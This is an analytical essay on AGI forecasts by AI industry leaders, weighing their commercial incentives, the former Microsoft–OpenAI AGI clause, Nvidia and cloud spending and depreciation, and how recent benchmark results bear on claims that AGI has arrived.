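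Huang's argument works best for defects that testing can find and customers will notice, such as an agent that deletes files. It is weaker when the harm falls on people who never bought the product, since they can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere. Withholding a model from sale also does nothing about risks from the developer's internal use. The weakness of Amodei's plan is that it depends on cooperation. A lab that slows down while its competitors don't may lose customers without making the world much safer. Trump's objection that China would benefit raises the same problem between countries.

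On 18 September CBS News published part of an interview with Huang. He put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero, and he wanted AI development to go "as fast as we can", in the words of CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. He also told CBS that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*.

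Huang's zero applies only to the end of the world by 2030, not to lesser disasters or later years. It is also probably a figure of speech, since in March he had used "zero percent" for the odds of AI agents building another Nvidia. Taken literally, it would mean that no evidence could ever change his mind. The difference between zero and a very small probability matters a lot here, because a 0.1% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 8 million lives.

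Huang's earlier answer was softer: he said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, considers that answer close to what supporters of a slowdown want, and sees the CBS interview as a reversal. The headline dates the softer remark to August, but the article discusses it together with his answers at the All-In Summit on 14 September. If he made the remark at the summit, his position hardened within four days.

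The two answers are easier to reconcile than Dina suggests, because a person can consistently tell companies to go as fast as they can and to stop if they lose control. But Huang's rule would leave the decision to stop to each company, which would be judging its own work while its competitors carried on. Amodei wants shared standards largely to deal with that problem. So even Huang's softer answer fell short of supporting a coordinated slowdown.

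### How far money explains the disagreement

Huang's position is the one you would expect given his company's interests. In July 2026 he suggested that his opponents also had commercial motives, telling Axios (2026) that some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage". He also called talk of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense". Expensive safety requirements could protect large labs from smaller ones, and a joint slowdown could save the labs money without changing their relative positions. A lab that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising that power.

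But those motives don't fully explain the timing. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, an odd time to tell investors that the industry should develop its main product more slowly. Amodei's statement was partly a claim against interest, one that would cost the speaker money if people believed it. His 5–10% figure softened the message for investors. If he meant that people use only 5–10% of existing models' potential, the value they get from AI could grow ten- to twentyfold without better models.

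That growth would also need a lot of computing, and chips are already scarce, so a moderate slowdown in training new models might cost Nvidia little over the next year or so. Huang may have been more worried about indirect effects, such as stricter laws, public opposition to data centres, and more hesitant customers. He told Axios that scaring workers and companies away from AI was a greater danger than the scenarios people warned about. He may also have thought Amodei was wrong. An executive's commercial interests can explain why he speaks up and what he emphasises, but they can't show whether AI is dangerous.

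### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

The incentives of companies that are both suppliers and developers, such as Microsoft, are harder to work out. For several years Microsoft also had a contract under which an official finding of AGI could cost it money.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied it with computing. In return, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. This condition protected OpenAI's mission to make AGI benefit everyone. But OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which left room for argument about how many kinds of work count as "most"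 and who decides which work is economically valuable.

A later agreement reportedly added a financial test. According to documents described by The Information in December 2024, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder notes that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* argued that the test favoured Microsoft because it would keep the partnership going almost indefinitely. The words "able to generate" could still have caused a dispute, since OpenAI might have claimed that a system was able to generate the profits long before they arrived.

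Microsoft (2025) announced a major revision of its agreement with OpenAI on 28 October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first, but it would lose several other benefits once the panel verified AGI, including its share of OpenAI's revenue. The revision also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own or with other partners, which made it more of a competitor to OpenAI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it would face limits on computing power, though these were far above what developers used to train the leading models of the time.

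The companies ended the arrangement on 27 April 2026. Under the new terms from Microsoft, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) interpret that phrase as ending the AGI clause.

| Period | How the companies would establish AGI | What Microsoft would lose | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's charter definition | Commercial rights to OpenAI's technology | Willison |
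| Later agreement, reported in 2024 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors | Commercial rights, though Microsoft would reportedly keep access to anything developed by 2030 | Willison; The Decoder |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Exclusive rights, Azure's exclusive access to OpenAI's programming interface, revenue payments, and rights to confidential research methods (which would end after 2030 anyway) | Microsoft |
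| From 27 April 2026 | No test | Nothing under the published terms | Microsoft |

### Whether the clause gave Microsoft a reason to deny AGI

Thurrott puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%. If OpenAI had revenue of $40 billion a year, each year that the panel delayed a finding of AGI would have been worth about $8 billion to Microsoft under the October 2025 terms, before subtracting what Microsoft paid OpenAI in return. Microsoft would also have benefited from keeping its exclusive rights for another year. OpenAI had the opposite incentive, because declaring AGI would have freed it from these obligations.

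Microsoft also stood to gain from AGI as a shareholder. Its stake of roughly 27% was worth about $135 billion in October 2025. If AGI raised OpenAI's value by 10%, the stake would gain $13.5 billion. That is more than a year of the payments in this example, and more than Microsoft's total revenue from the relationship, which was about $9.5 billion according to trial testimony reported by Quartz (2026). So Microsoft had no reason to hope that AGI was far away, and it would have done best if OpenAI built something as valuable as AGI and nobody certified it.

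Nadella's public statements look consistent with that motive. In February 2025, when OpenAI could have weakened Microsoft's position by claiming to have reached an AGI milestone, he dismissed "self-claiming some AGI milestone". On the day of the October 2025 revision, he reportedly called the term AGI "nonsensical". Seven months after the clause ended, he said he was "AGI-pilled".

Three remarks are too few to show that the contract shaped what Nadella said, and AI improved a lot over the same period. He also didn't declare in November 2026 that AGI had arrived, even though the contract no longer gave him a reason not to. His reluctance probably had other causes. The Decoder points out that he expects ordinary industries that use AI as a commodity to benefit most, and that this suits Microsoft because Azure grows when those industries adopt AI. He has also argued that platforms will capture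 more of AI's value than frontier model developers will, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella explains the AGI "Winner's Curse"*. Microsoft sells such a platform, so he would have reason to play down AGI even if the clause had never existed.

### How Google, Amazon and SpaceX differ

Google trains its Gemini models itself, so it doesn't depend on a licence that AGI could end. If Gemini reached AGI first, Google would keep the benefit, which gives its leaders much the same motive as OpenAI's to say that AGI is near. If Anthropic did so first using rented Google chips, Google would still earn something as its supplier and shareholder. A supplier's incentives alone would lead Google to oppose Amodei's proposal, but Demis Hassabis of Google sounded more like the head of a lab when he expressed sympathy with Amodei's safety concerns.

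Amazon's position is closer to Nvidia's, since it supplies competing labs. It already owns part of Anthropic, and Directions on Microsoft reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and that OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon can therefore profit whichever of the two labs does better. Like Nvidia, it gains from broad growth in AI use, which fits Andy Jassy's focus on demand. Amazon also competes with Nvidia in chips, but it needs so much computing power that it is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. Its shares in the labs give it some reason to encourage belief in AGI, though Jassy has rarely used the term.

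Musk's support for a slowdown is the most surprising from a supplier's point of view, because SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic, though their contract may protect some of that income if development slows. SpaceX also trains the Grok models, and a developer that trails its competitors can use a slowdown to catch up. A sincere fear of AI would also explain his support, and we can't tell from his endorsement alone which motive mattered more.

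## Checking the forecast against the supplier's spending and accounts

An executive can forecast AGI without risking money, but a company that orders parts three years ahead loses money if it misjudges demand. Its spending can therefore show whether it acts as if it believes the forecast, though only if that belief would change its spending. If a supplier would double its orders whether it expected AGI by 2029 or only strong demand for today's AI, a doubled order is no evidence that it expects AGI.

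A company can also back its belief with money and be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to fill it, and several went bankrupt when traffic grew too slowly. Some companies spend mainly because they fear falling behind a competitor. Some financial commitments, such as Nvidia's investments in its customers and guarantees for them, help sell chips whether or not AGI arrives.

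### Nvidia's orders for parts

Nvidia has to reserve memory and manufacturing capacity long before it sells a finished system. Its commitments to suppliers have grown much faster than its sales.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Revenue in the quarter | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about $50 billion | $57.0 billion | NVIDIA |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | about $82 billion | NVIDIA |
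| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | NVIDIA; NVIDIA |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $115.8 billion | Shilov; NVIDIA |

Shilov gives a total of $540 billion when commitments to customers are included.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reported in August that Nvidia had committed to buy up to $160 billion of memory, including a supply deal with SK Hynix. Nvidia's total supply commitments rose by the same amount during the quarter, from $119 billion to $279 billion. NVIDIA's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* attributes the rise "primarily" to memory, which suggests that other parts account for some of it. But Nvidia also received parts it had ordered earlier, which lowered the total, so its new orders probably exceeded $160 billion. The safest reading of the $160 billion figure is the net increase in all supply commitments.

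Some of the increase also reflects higher prices. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts in August that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further. If the price of memory doubles, a company that orders the same number of memory chips doubles its commitment, even if it expects no extra demand.

Nvidia's forecasts imply revenue of about $740 billion in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. At a gross margin of 72–73%, it would spend roughly $205 billion that year to make its products, so $390 billion would pay for nearly two years of production. Kress said that the largest commitments fall in the first three years, and Kerravala reports that the supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

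We can't tell from Nvidia's commitments whether it expects AGI in 2028 or only strong demand for today's AI. During a memory shortage, strong demand alone would be a good reason to reserve this much. A chip maker that expected AGI in 2028 might reserve even more for 2029 and 2030, or it might reserve less, in case AGI soon designed chips that needed different parts. A very large order for 2030 that Nvidia could not cancel would be more informative, especially if ordinary demand forecasts could not justify it.

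Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October, through share buybacks and dividends. This doesn't necessarily mean that its managers doubt AGI is near, because they may not have been able to spend the money on more capacity. Nvidia says it is already trying to get all the supply it can, and money can't immediately produce a memory factory. Managers who expected an AGI boom might also want to buy back their company's shares before the price rose.

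### A growth forecast for one year

In August, Nvidia forecast growth of about 70% in fiscal 2028. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said it was the company's first forecast for a full year ahead. Analysts had expected 44%, or more than $100 billion less in revenue, according to *Nvidia postQ* (Kyal, 2026). In November, Nvidia raised the forecast to about 75%, and management cited rising demand and more support from suppliers, according to *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (EconoTimes, 2026).

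The extra five percentage points are worth about $21 billion if Nvidia meets its forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the quarter to January 2027, which would bring the fiscal 2027 total to about $424 billion. Revenue that quarter would be 12% higher than in the previous one, but the quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so average weekly revenue would rise only about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion.

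Huang published his "AGI has arrived" post between the two forecasts. Nvidia can sell only what its suppliers can make, so its managers might have raised the forecast by just five points even if they were certain of AGI. The small increase therefore doesn't show that they doubted him.

This memory shortage also makes Nvidia's final revenue weaker evidence about AGI. Nvidia could reach $740 billion without AGI if it gets enough parts and finds buyers for its systems. A shortfall caused by scarce memory wouldn't be evidence against AGI either. A shortfall with plenty of unsold chips would be more informative, because it would show that demand even for ordinary AI was lower than expected.

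Huang's explanation of the 70% in NVIDIA's transcript did not depend on AGI. He pointed to larger models, the spread of agents, and non-hyperscaler customers, whose purchases he said were growing 100% a year.

### What the clouds spend on chips and buildings

Kress put capital expenditure by the five largest hyperscalers at nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent more than $172 billion in the quarter to September 2026. Oracle, a smaller cloud provider, told investors in December 2025 to expect about $50 billion of capital spending in the fiscal year to May 2026, more than double the $21 billion of the year before.

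These totals include chips that a cloud company may replace in five years and buildings it may use for several decades. Microsoft spent $34 billion, about three-quarters of its total, on shorter-lived assets and about $11 billion on land, buildings and other long-lived assets. In late 2025 Alphabet said about 60% of its spending went on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment. The two splits aren't directly comparable, because Alphabet's 40% combines networking equipment with buildings, which last much longer. Amazon's total is harder to divide because it covers more than data centres.

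Oracle says it spends most of its capital on equipment because it leases its buildings. In December 2025 it disclosed $248 billion in future lease commitments, nearly all for data centres and other cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Its capital expenditure therefore leaves out most of its long-term commitment to cloud capacity.

Similarly, about two-thirds of the cost of a Vera Rubin data centre goes to Nvidia equipment that the owner will eventually replace, and much of the rest goes to longer-lasting assets such as the building and its power supply.

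A chip installed in 2027 has to earn back its cost by about 2032. A cloud company that expected AGI in 2029 would want that chip, and so would one that expected only good demand for programming agents. A company that signs a long lease is counting on computing demand in the 2040s, but that demand could be high with or without AGI. The split between spending on chips and buildings therefore shows how far ahead a company is planning, but very little about what it thinks AI will be able to do.

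Comparing spending with signed contracts is more revealing. A cloud company that builds far more than its customers have ordered must expect some new source of demand, and AGI could be that source. Amazon and Microsoft, however, report that they have too little capacity for their existing customers. Kress put the cloud industry's backlog at more than $2 trillion. Revenue from those contracts must cover electricity and staff as well as chips, so it would be wrong to compare the whole backlog with capital expenditure. Still, customers have already ordered much of the capacity being built. Some of those customers are AI labs that expect AGI soon, and in those cases the cloud company is betting that the lab can pay, whether or not it agrees with the lab's timeline.

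### How long a server lasts

When a company buys a server, it spreads the cost over the server's useful life instead of counting it all against that year's profit. The yearly charge is called depreciation. Suppose a cloud company buys $30 billion of servers and expects them to be worth nothing at the end of their useful life. Over six years, depreciation is $5 billion a year. Over five years, it is $6 billion a year, so reported profit before tax is $1 billion lower in each of the first five years and $5 billion higher in the sixth, although the company pays the same $30 billion.

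The effect is larger if the company shortens the schedule partway through. After two years on the six-year schedule, $20 billion of the cost remains. If the company then cuts the total life to five years, it has to charge that $20 billion over the remaining three years, which raises the annual charge by a third, from $5 billion to about $6.7 billion.

Companies choose the useful lives of their assets, within accounting rules and subject to audit. Their annual reports show that most had lengthened them by the end of 2025.

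| Company | Change in the assumed life of servers | Effective from |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Four years to six | July 2022 |
| Google | Four years to six | January 2023 |
| Amazon | Five years to six, then back to five for some servers | January 2024, then January 2025 |
| Oracle | Five years to six | June 2024 |
| Meta | Five years to five and a half | January 2025 |

In the same month, Amazon shortened its estimate of how long some of its servers would last, and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon said technology was developing faster, particularly in AI, and expected the change to reduce its 2025 operating income by about $0.7 billion. Meta expected its change to reduce 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Both companies were buying large numbers of AI chips, so their opposite choices show how much these estimates depend on judgement. Amazon's choice is more persuasive because it lowered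 its reported profit.

A company that expected AGI could justify depreciating its servers over either five years or six. If AGI soon designed much better chips, today's would quickly become obsolete, and a prudent company would use the shorter period. If AGI created more demand for chips than factories could meet, even old chips would stay valuable, and the longer period would be reasonable. A company that expected no AGI could also choose either period, based on how its older servers had performed.

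### Michael Burry's charge and the replies

In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, wrote on X that the hyperscalers were inflating their profits. He argued that Nvidia's products had a cycle of two to three years, so companies buying more of them should not be lengthening the period over which they depreciate their equipment. He estimated that the hyperscalers would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 Oracle would be overstating its earnings by about 27% and Meta by about 21%. Burry had a financial interest too, since his fund had recently disclosed put options on Nvidia, which gain value when its shares fall.

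Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciated its chips over four to six years because the chips lasted that long. It said that older chips such as the A100, released in 2020, were still busy and profitable. Days earlier, in NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress had said that A100s shipped six years before were still running at full utilisation. Nvidia had announced the A100 only five and a half years before the call, but her main point stands. VectorShift's summary of the call also lists three generations of Nvidia GPUs as fully used.

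Burry had a point when he answered that a company may use a chip without making a good return on it. Suppose a server costs $300,000 and its owner charges $50,000 a year in depreciation over six years. In the fifth year it earns $40,000 in rent and costs $15,000 to run. The owner should keep it running, because it earns $25,000 more than it costs to run. But that $25,000 covers only half of the year's depreciation, so the six-year life has made the company's earlier profits look too high. An outsider would see a fully used server whether or not it covered its depreciation.

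Full use of older chips is also weaker evidence during a shortage, because customers rent whatever they can get. A better test would be how much rent five-year-old chips earn, after power costs, when customers can easily get new ones.

Some of Nvidia's sales claims support Burry's case. In August 2026 Kress said that Vera Rubin handles 30 times as much work per megawatt as Grace Blackwell Ultra, at a cost per token 35 times lower. On the same call she described Nvidia's computing as "durable". If a data centre can't get more electricity, an owner who believes the performance claim has a strong reason to remove Grace Blackwell systems long before they are six years old. The two claims can both be true while chips are scarcer than power, and the gains on customers' ordinary work may be smaller than Kress's figures. But a supplier benefits from making both claims, because a long life makes a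 purchase look cheaper and a big improvement encourages customers to buy again.

The sums involved have grown since Burry wrote. Kress expects the hyperscalers to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027. If two-thirds of that goes on chips and related equipment, depreciation on that year's purchases would be about $144 billion a year when spread over six years, or about $289 billion a year over three.

Burry's dispute with Nvidia is about whether cloud companies are as profitable as they look. Either side could be right about the accounts, whether AGI arrives in 2028 or never.

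### Whom Microsoft turns away

In June 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* that Microsoft divides its limited computing between customers of its Azure cloud, its own applications, and research on its own AI models. He said Microsoft was not selling "raw GPUs", meaning chips rented without its other services, to a group of new AI labs he called "Neolabs". He wished he could add more of them, but did not have the capacity.

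He described such sales as "easy money" that would raise Azure's revenue in the short term. Microsoft preferred to keep capacity for the customers who had trusted it longest, especially businesses. Thompson pointed out that Azure's growth had narrowly missed expectations in January 2026, when Microsoft gave more computing to its own research and applications. Nadella replied that investors were right to ask about the latest quarter, but he also had to make sure Microsoft would be thriving ten quarters later.

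On Microsoft's earnings call for the quarter to September 2024, Nadella had already called selling raw GPUs for training "a business we turn away", so the policy was not a response to any recent change in AGI timelines. He said that many buyers were technology companies spending venture capital, and that he preferred demand from businesses and Microsoft's own products. This was partly a concern about credit, since a start-up that loses its investors can't keep renting chips.

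Microsoft's refusal to supply the new labs does not, on its own, show whether it expects AGI soon. If it does, it would have reason to save the chips for its own researchers or for OpenAI, in which it holds a large stake. But it would also have reason to refuse the labs if it expected only strong demand for today's AI, since it could supply banks and retailers that will still be customers in ten years.

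Microsoft's use of the capacity it keeps is more useful evidence. Nadella said he did not want to commit all of it to one model company, and expected OpenAI and Anthropic to build more of their own data centres over time. He also wanted sites spread around the world, rather than 10 gigawatts in Texas. Those choices suit a company that plans to serve many ordinary customers. A company convinced that its partner was about to build AGI might have committed more of its computing to that partner, especially if it expected the first lab to reach AGI to take most of the profits.

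Nadella's product plans also suggest this. He wants each business to train models on its own data and keep what the models learn. He told Thompson that two frontier models would be enough if the world were going to have only two firms, but that Microsoft was building for a world with at least as many firms as today. This plan is consistent with his later worry about AI leaving only one firm. The plan also gives Microsoft a reason to bet against that outcome, which would leave it with few customers.

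He also limited how much he bet on any single moment. In November 2025 he told Patel that Nvidia had sped up its chip releases, and that he did not want to get stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation. A buyer who expected AGI within two years might have cared less about owning ageing chips afterwards. But such a buyer could also have wanted better chips for the same AGI project a year later.

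Together, these decisions are modest evidence that Nadella was not basing his plans on AGI arriving in the next few years. The evidence would be stronger if he had given figures for how much computing goes to research, to applications and to Azure, though a sharp rise in research's share would support the opposite reading. When Thompson asked whether Microsoft had invested too little, Nadella said, "Not really," and noted that it had started building earlier than its competitors.

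### Looking for AGI in an annual report

An annual report is a good place to check whether an executive's forecast has affected the company's formal plans. A reader can search it for "artificial general intelligence", "AGI" and "superintelligence" and note where they appear. A mention in the list of risks may mean only that the company's lawyers want to cover every possibility. A mention in a description of a contract, such as Microsoft's former agreement with OpenAI, may show that AGI would change what one company owes the other, but it does not show when either company expects AGI.

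An AGI forecast carries much more weight if managers use it to justify a number in the accounts. They might shorten the estimated life of their servers because they expect AI to design better ones, or write down a software business because they expect AGI to replace it. Amazon's 2024 annual report comes fairly close to the first case, since it cites the pace of AI development as a reason for shortening server lives. But Amazon was describing progress it had already observed, and it didn't need a view about AGI to make the change.

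The complete absence of the term "AGI" is only weak evidence that the company doubts AGI is near, because accountants have no standard way to record an expectation of AGI and lawyers discourage predictions that shareholders could later sue over. The absence matters more when the chief executive has publicly said that AGI will transform the company's business within a few years, because investors should then find some trace of that change in its stated risks, asset values or spending plans.

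## Scoring the claims against what AI can do

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made three AGI forecasts in 2023 and 2024. They are the easiest of the suppliers' claims to score because he defined AGI by tests. The first forecast runs until November 2028 and the other two until March 2029. AI has already met the two easier versions. The hardest version says AI will do well on "every single" test, and whether AI has met it depends on how literally one takes those words.

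### Gastroenterology exams since 2023

At Stanford in March 2024, Huang named gastroenterology as one exam that AI still struggled with. A 2023 study supports him. Kelly Suchman and colleagues gave ChatGPT two self-assessment tests from the American College of Gastroenterology. ChatGPT-3 got 65.1% of the 455 questions right and ChatGPT-4 got 62.4%, both below the 70% needed to pass, according to Medical Xpress (2023).

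Newer models soon passed. Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, tested 48 models on the College's 2022 questions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 70.35% in March and April 2024, just above the usual pass mark and within weeks of Huang's talk. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81.6% that September. DeepSeek later did about as well on the 455-question assessment that ChatGPT had failed. Becker's ASC wrongly called that self-assessment the board exam in its headline, *DeepSeek passes GI board exam*.

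Models have also passed European tests. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* (Simsek, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 203 practice questions, and all passed. *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o* (Jaworski, Dolata and colleagues, 2026) used the real exam that Polish doctors sat in spring 2025 to qualify as specialists.

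| Test | Model | Score | Pass mark | Human score | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US self-assessment, 455 questions | ChatGPT-3 | 65.1% | 70% | Not reported | Medical Xpress |
| US self-assessment, 455 questions | DeepSeek | 81.5% | 70% | Not reported | Becker's ASC |
| US self-assessment of 2022, 300 questions | o1-preview | 81.6% | 70% | 74.5% (average test-taker) | Naderi and colleagues |
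| European practice questions, 203 | o1 | 84.0% | 61.5% | 50.9% (average of four doctors) | Simsek and colleagues |
| Polish specialist exam, 120 questions | GPT-5 | 86.7% | 60% | Not reported | Jaworski and colleagues |

The four doctors in the European study are a poor basis for comparison because two of them were trainees who had not yet studied for the exam. The 74.5% average on the American test is better because it comes from the exam's real candidates.

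The same model's score can also vary widely with the questions and how researchers ask them. GPT-4 scored 62.4% in the 2023 study and 66.5% when Naderi and colleagues tested it. Simsek and colleagues cite another study in which it scored 76.3% on the American self-assessment, slightly above the average human. So a single failing score is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

A bigger weakness of most of these results is that they come from tests without images. Of the 300 questions in the 2022 American test, 138 include images, but Naderi and colleagues used only the text. Simsek and colleagues left out image questions altogether. *GI-Bench* (2026) tested models on images from endoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the gut with a camera. GPT-5's descriptions of the images scored much higher for language (3.98 on average) than for factual accuracy (1.60). Google's Gemini 3 Pro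 scored 2.35 for accuracy.

The score a model should have to reach is also debatable. Arvind Trindade, who co-wrote the 2023 study, told The Hospitalist (2023) that one might expect a physician to score "99%, or at least 95%". None of the models in the table reached 95%, but neither did the average doctor who took the American test. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and current models would probably score higher.

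### The hardest exams of late 2026

AI now answers nearly every question correctly on some very hard academic tests. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 science questions on which experts with doctorates score about 65%. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model came out in September 2026. It also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems.

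Humanity's Last Exam has remained difficult for longer. Specialists wrote its 2,500 questions, in dozens of subjects, to be hard for AI and impossible to answer with a quick internet search. The best model scored 8.3% when the exam came out, and the record was 48.4% by February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). In OpenAI's September table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and Astra 57.2%, both using tools. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* lists a best score of 55.5% on the text questions alone, for the slightly older Claude Fable 5.

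Human experts score about 90% on this exam, but only in their own fields. A specialist in one subject would presumably do badly on most of the others, so the best models probably beat any one person on the whole exam but lose to a panel of experts. New scores will be harder to compare with old ones because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its overall index with a refined set of 1,000 questions. It also drew 60% of the index from tests whose questions or answers are private, which makes a model less likely to score well just because the answers were in its training data.

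In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google DeepMind researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as one asking how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a family. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, with 92.4%.

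Much of that fall comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that gets each question right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get all four right about 89% of the time. The kind of mistake is more informative, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. *GI-Bench* found the same weakness in endoscopy, and here it appears with everyday objects such as coffee mugs.

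### Why "every single test" is hard to settle

AI has already matched a normal person on many tests, as Huang's DealBook forecast required. His GTC forecast depended on an agreed set of tests, and nobody has formally agreed on one. But AI would do very well, or beat most people, on almost any plausible set of written academic exams.

Huang's Stanford forecast covered every test that anyone in the computer industry could think of. Taken literally, that list has no end, because researchers write harder or different tests once AI masters the old ones. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, did not exist when Huang spoke. Failing even one test would refute the forecast, so an AI that did well on 990 tests out of 1,000 would still fall short. Huang also never said what score counts as doing well.

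It seems fairer to score the forecast on the kinds of exam people were taking in March 2024 and to count an average human score as doing well. By that standard the forecast is nearly met, and the main gap is questions that depend on images. If the forecast is taken literally, the outcome is unclear and may still be unclear in March 2029.

### The billion-dollar company

In March 2026, Huang said "I think we've achieved AGI," accepting Lex Fridman's definition of AGI as an AI that could build and run a billion-dollar technology company. He named no such AI-run company then, or when he spoke about AGI again in August and September. Without a documented case, his claim is unproven by that definition.

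Fridman asked about an ability, which AI could have before anyone uses it. But it is hard to show that an AI can run a company without letting it run one. A convincing case would include a valuation from investors or a buyer, and records showing that the AI chose the product, found the customers and managed the staff. A founder who uses agents to do the work of 50 employees wouldn't count, because the founder still runs the company.

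One success might not prove the claim either. Suppose people set a million agents to start companies, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding by luck. About ten would succeed, and each would look like proof if nobody counted the failures. Huang's example, a silly app that becomes popular and soon shuts down, is this kind of success.

Tests of shorter business tasks suggest that AI would still need a lot of help to run a company. On AutomationBench, which measures how well agents complete work in business software, OpenAI reports 41.4% for Astra, more than double the 18.1% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still fails more than half of the tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on work in eleven valuable fields, including finance, law and chip design, and the best model scored just 12%. The paper chose fields where top-level ability pays most, so many people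 would probably score badly too. The 12% shows how much of this work AI can't yet do, but not whether AI is better or worse than a typical professional.

### Measuring "AGI has arrived"

Huang did not define AGI in his post of 6 September 2026, "AGI has arrived", so readers can score the claim only against other people's definitions. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI series of tests, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had just tested the OpenAI model that prompted Huang's congratulations. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, where it has to work out the rules and the goal.

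The ARC-AGI puzzles were still surprisingly difficult for AI models in March, Kahn reported. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored up to 99.9% and, in one set of runs, needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI. It called the result a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

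Astra's score also depended heavily on what it could carry over from one step to the next. When it had only the notes it chose to keep, its best score was 62.7%. It reached 99.9% when the testers used OpenAI's own system, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a broader measure in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Using a well-tested theory of human intelligence, they divide ability into ten areas worth ten points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

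| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A straight line through the two totals would reach 100 in early 2029, but two points are a poor basis for a trend. Both models scored zero for storing memories. GPT-5 also reached the maximum in mathematics and in reading and writing, where GPT-4 had scored well below it, so later models can't add to the total in those areas.

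Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every area the same weight. A system that can't retain anything new could lose only ten points for it, and Reynolds doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. This is a good objection to reading a score of 57 as "57% of the way to AGI", but a weaker one to the definition itself, because a system with a zero in any area can't reach 100.

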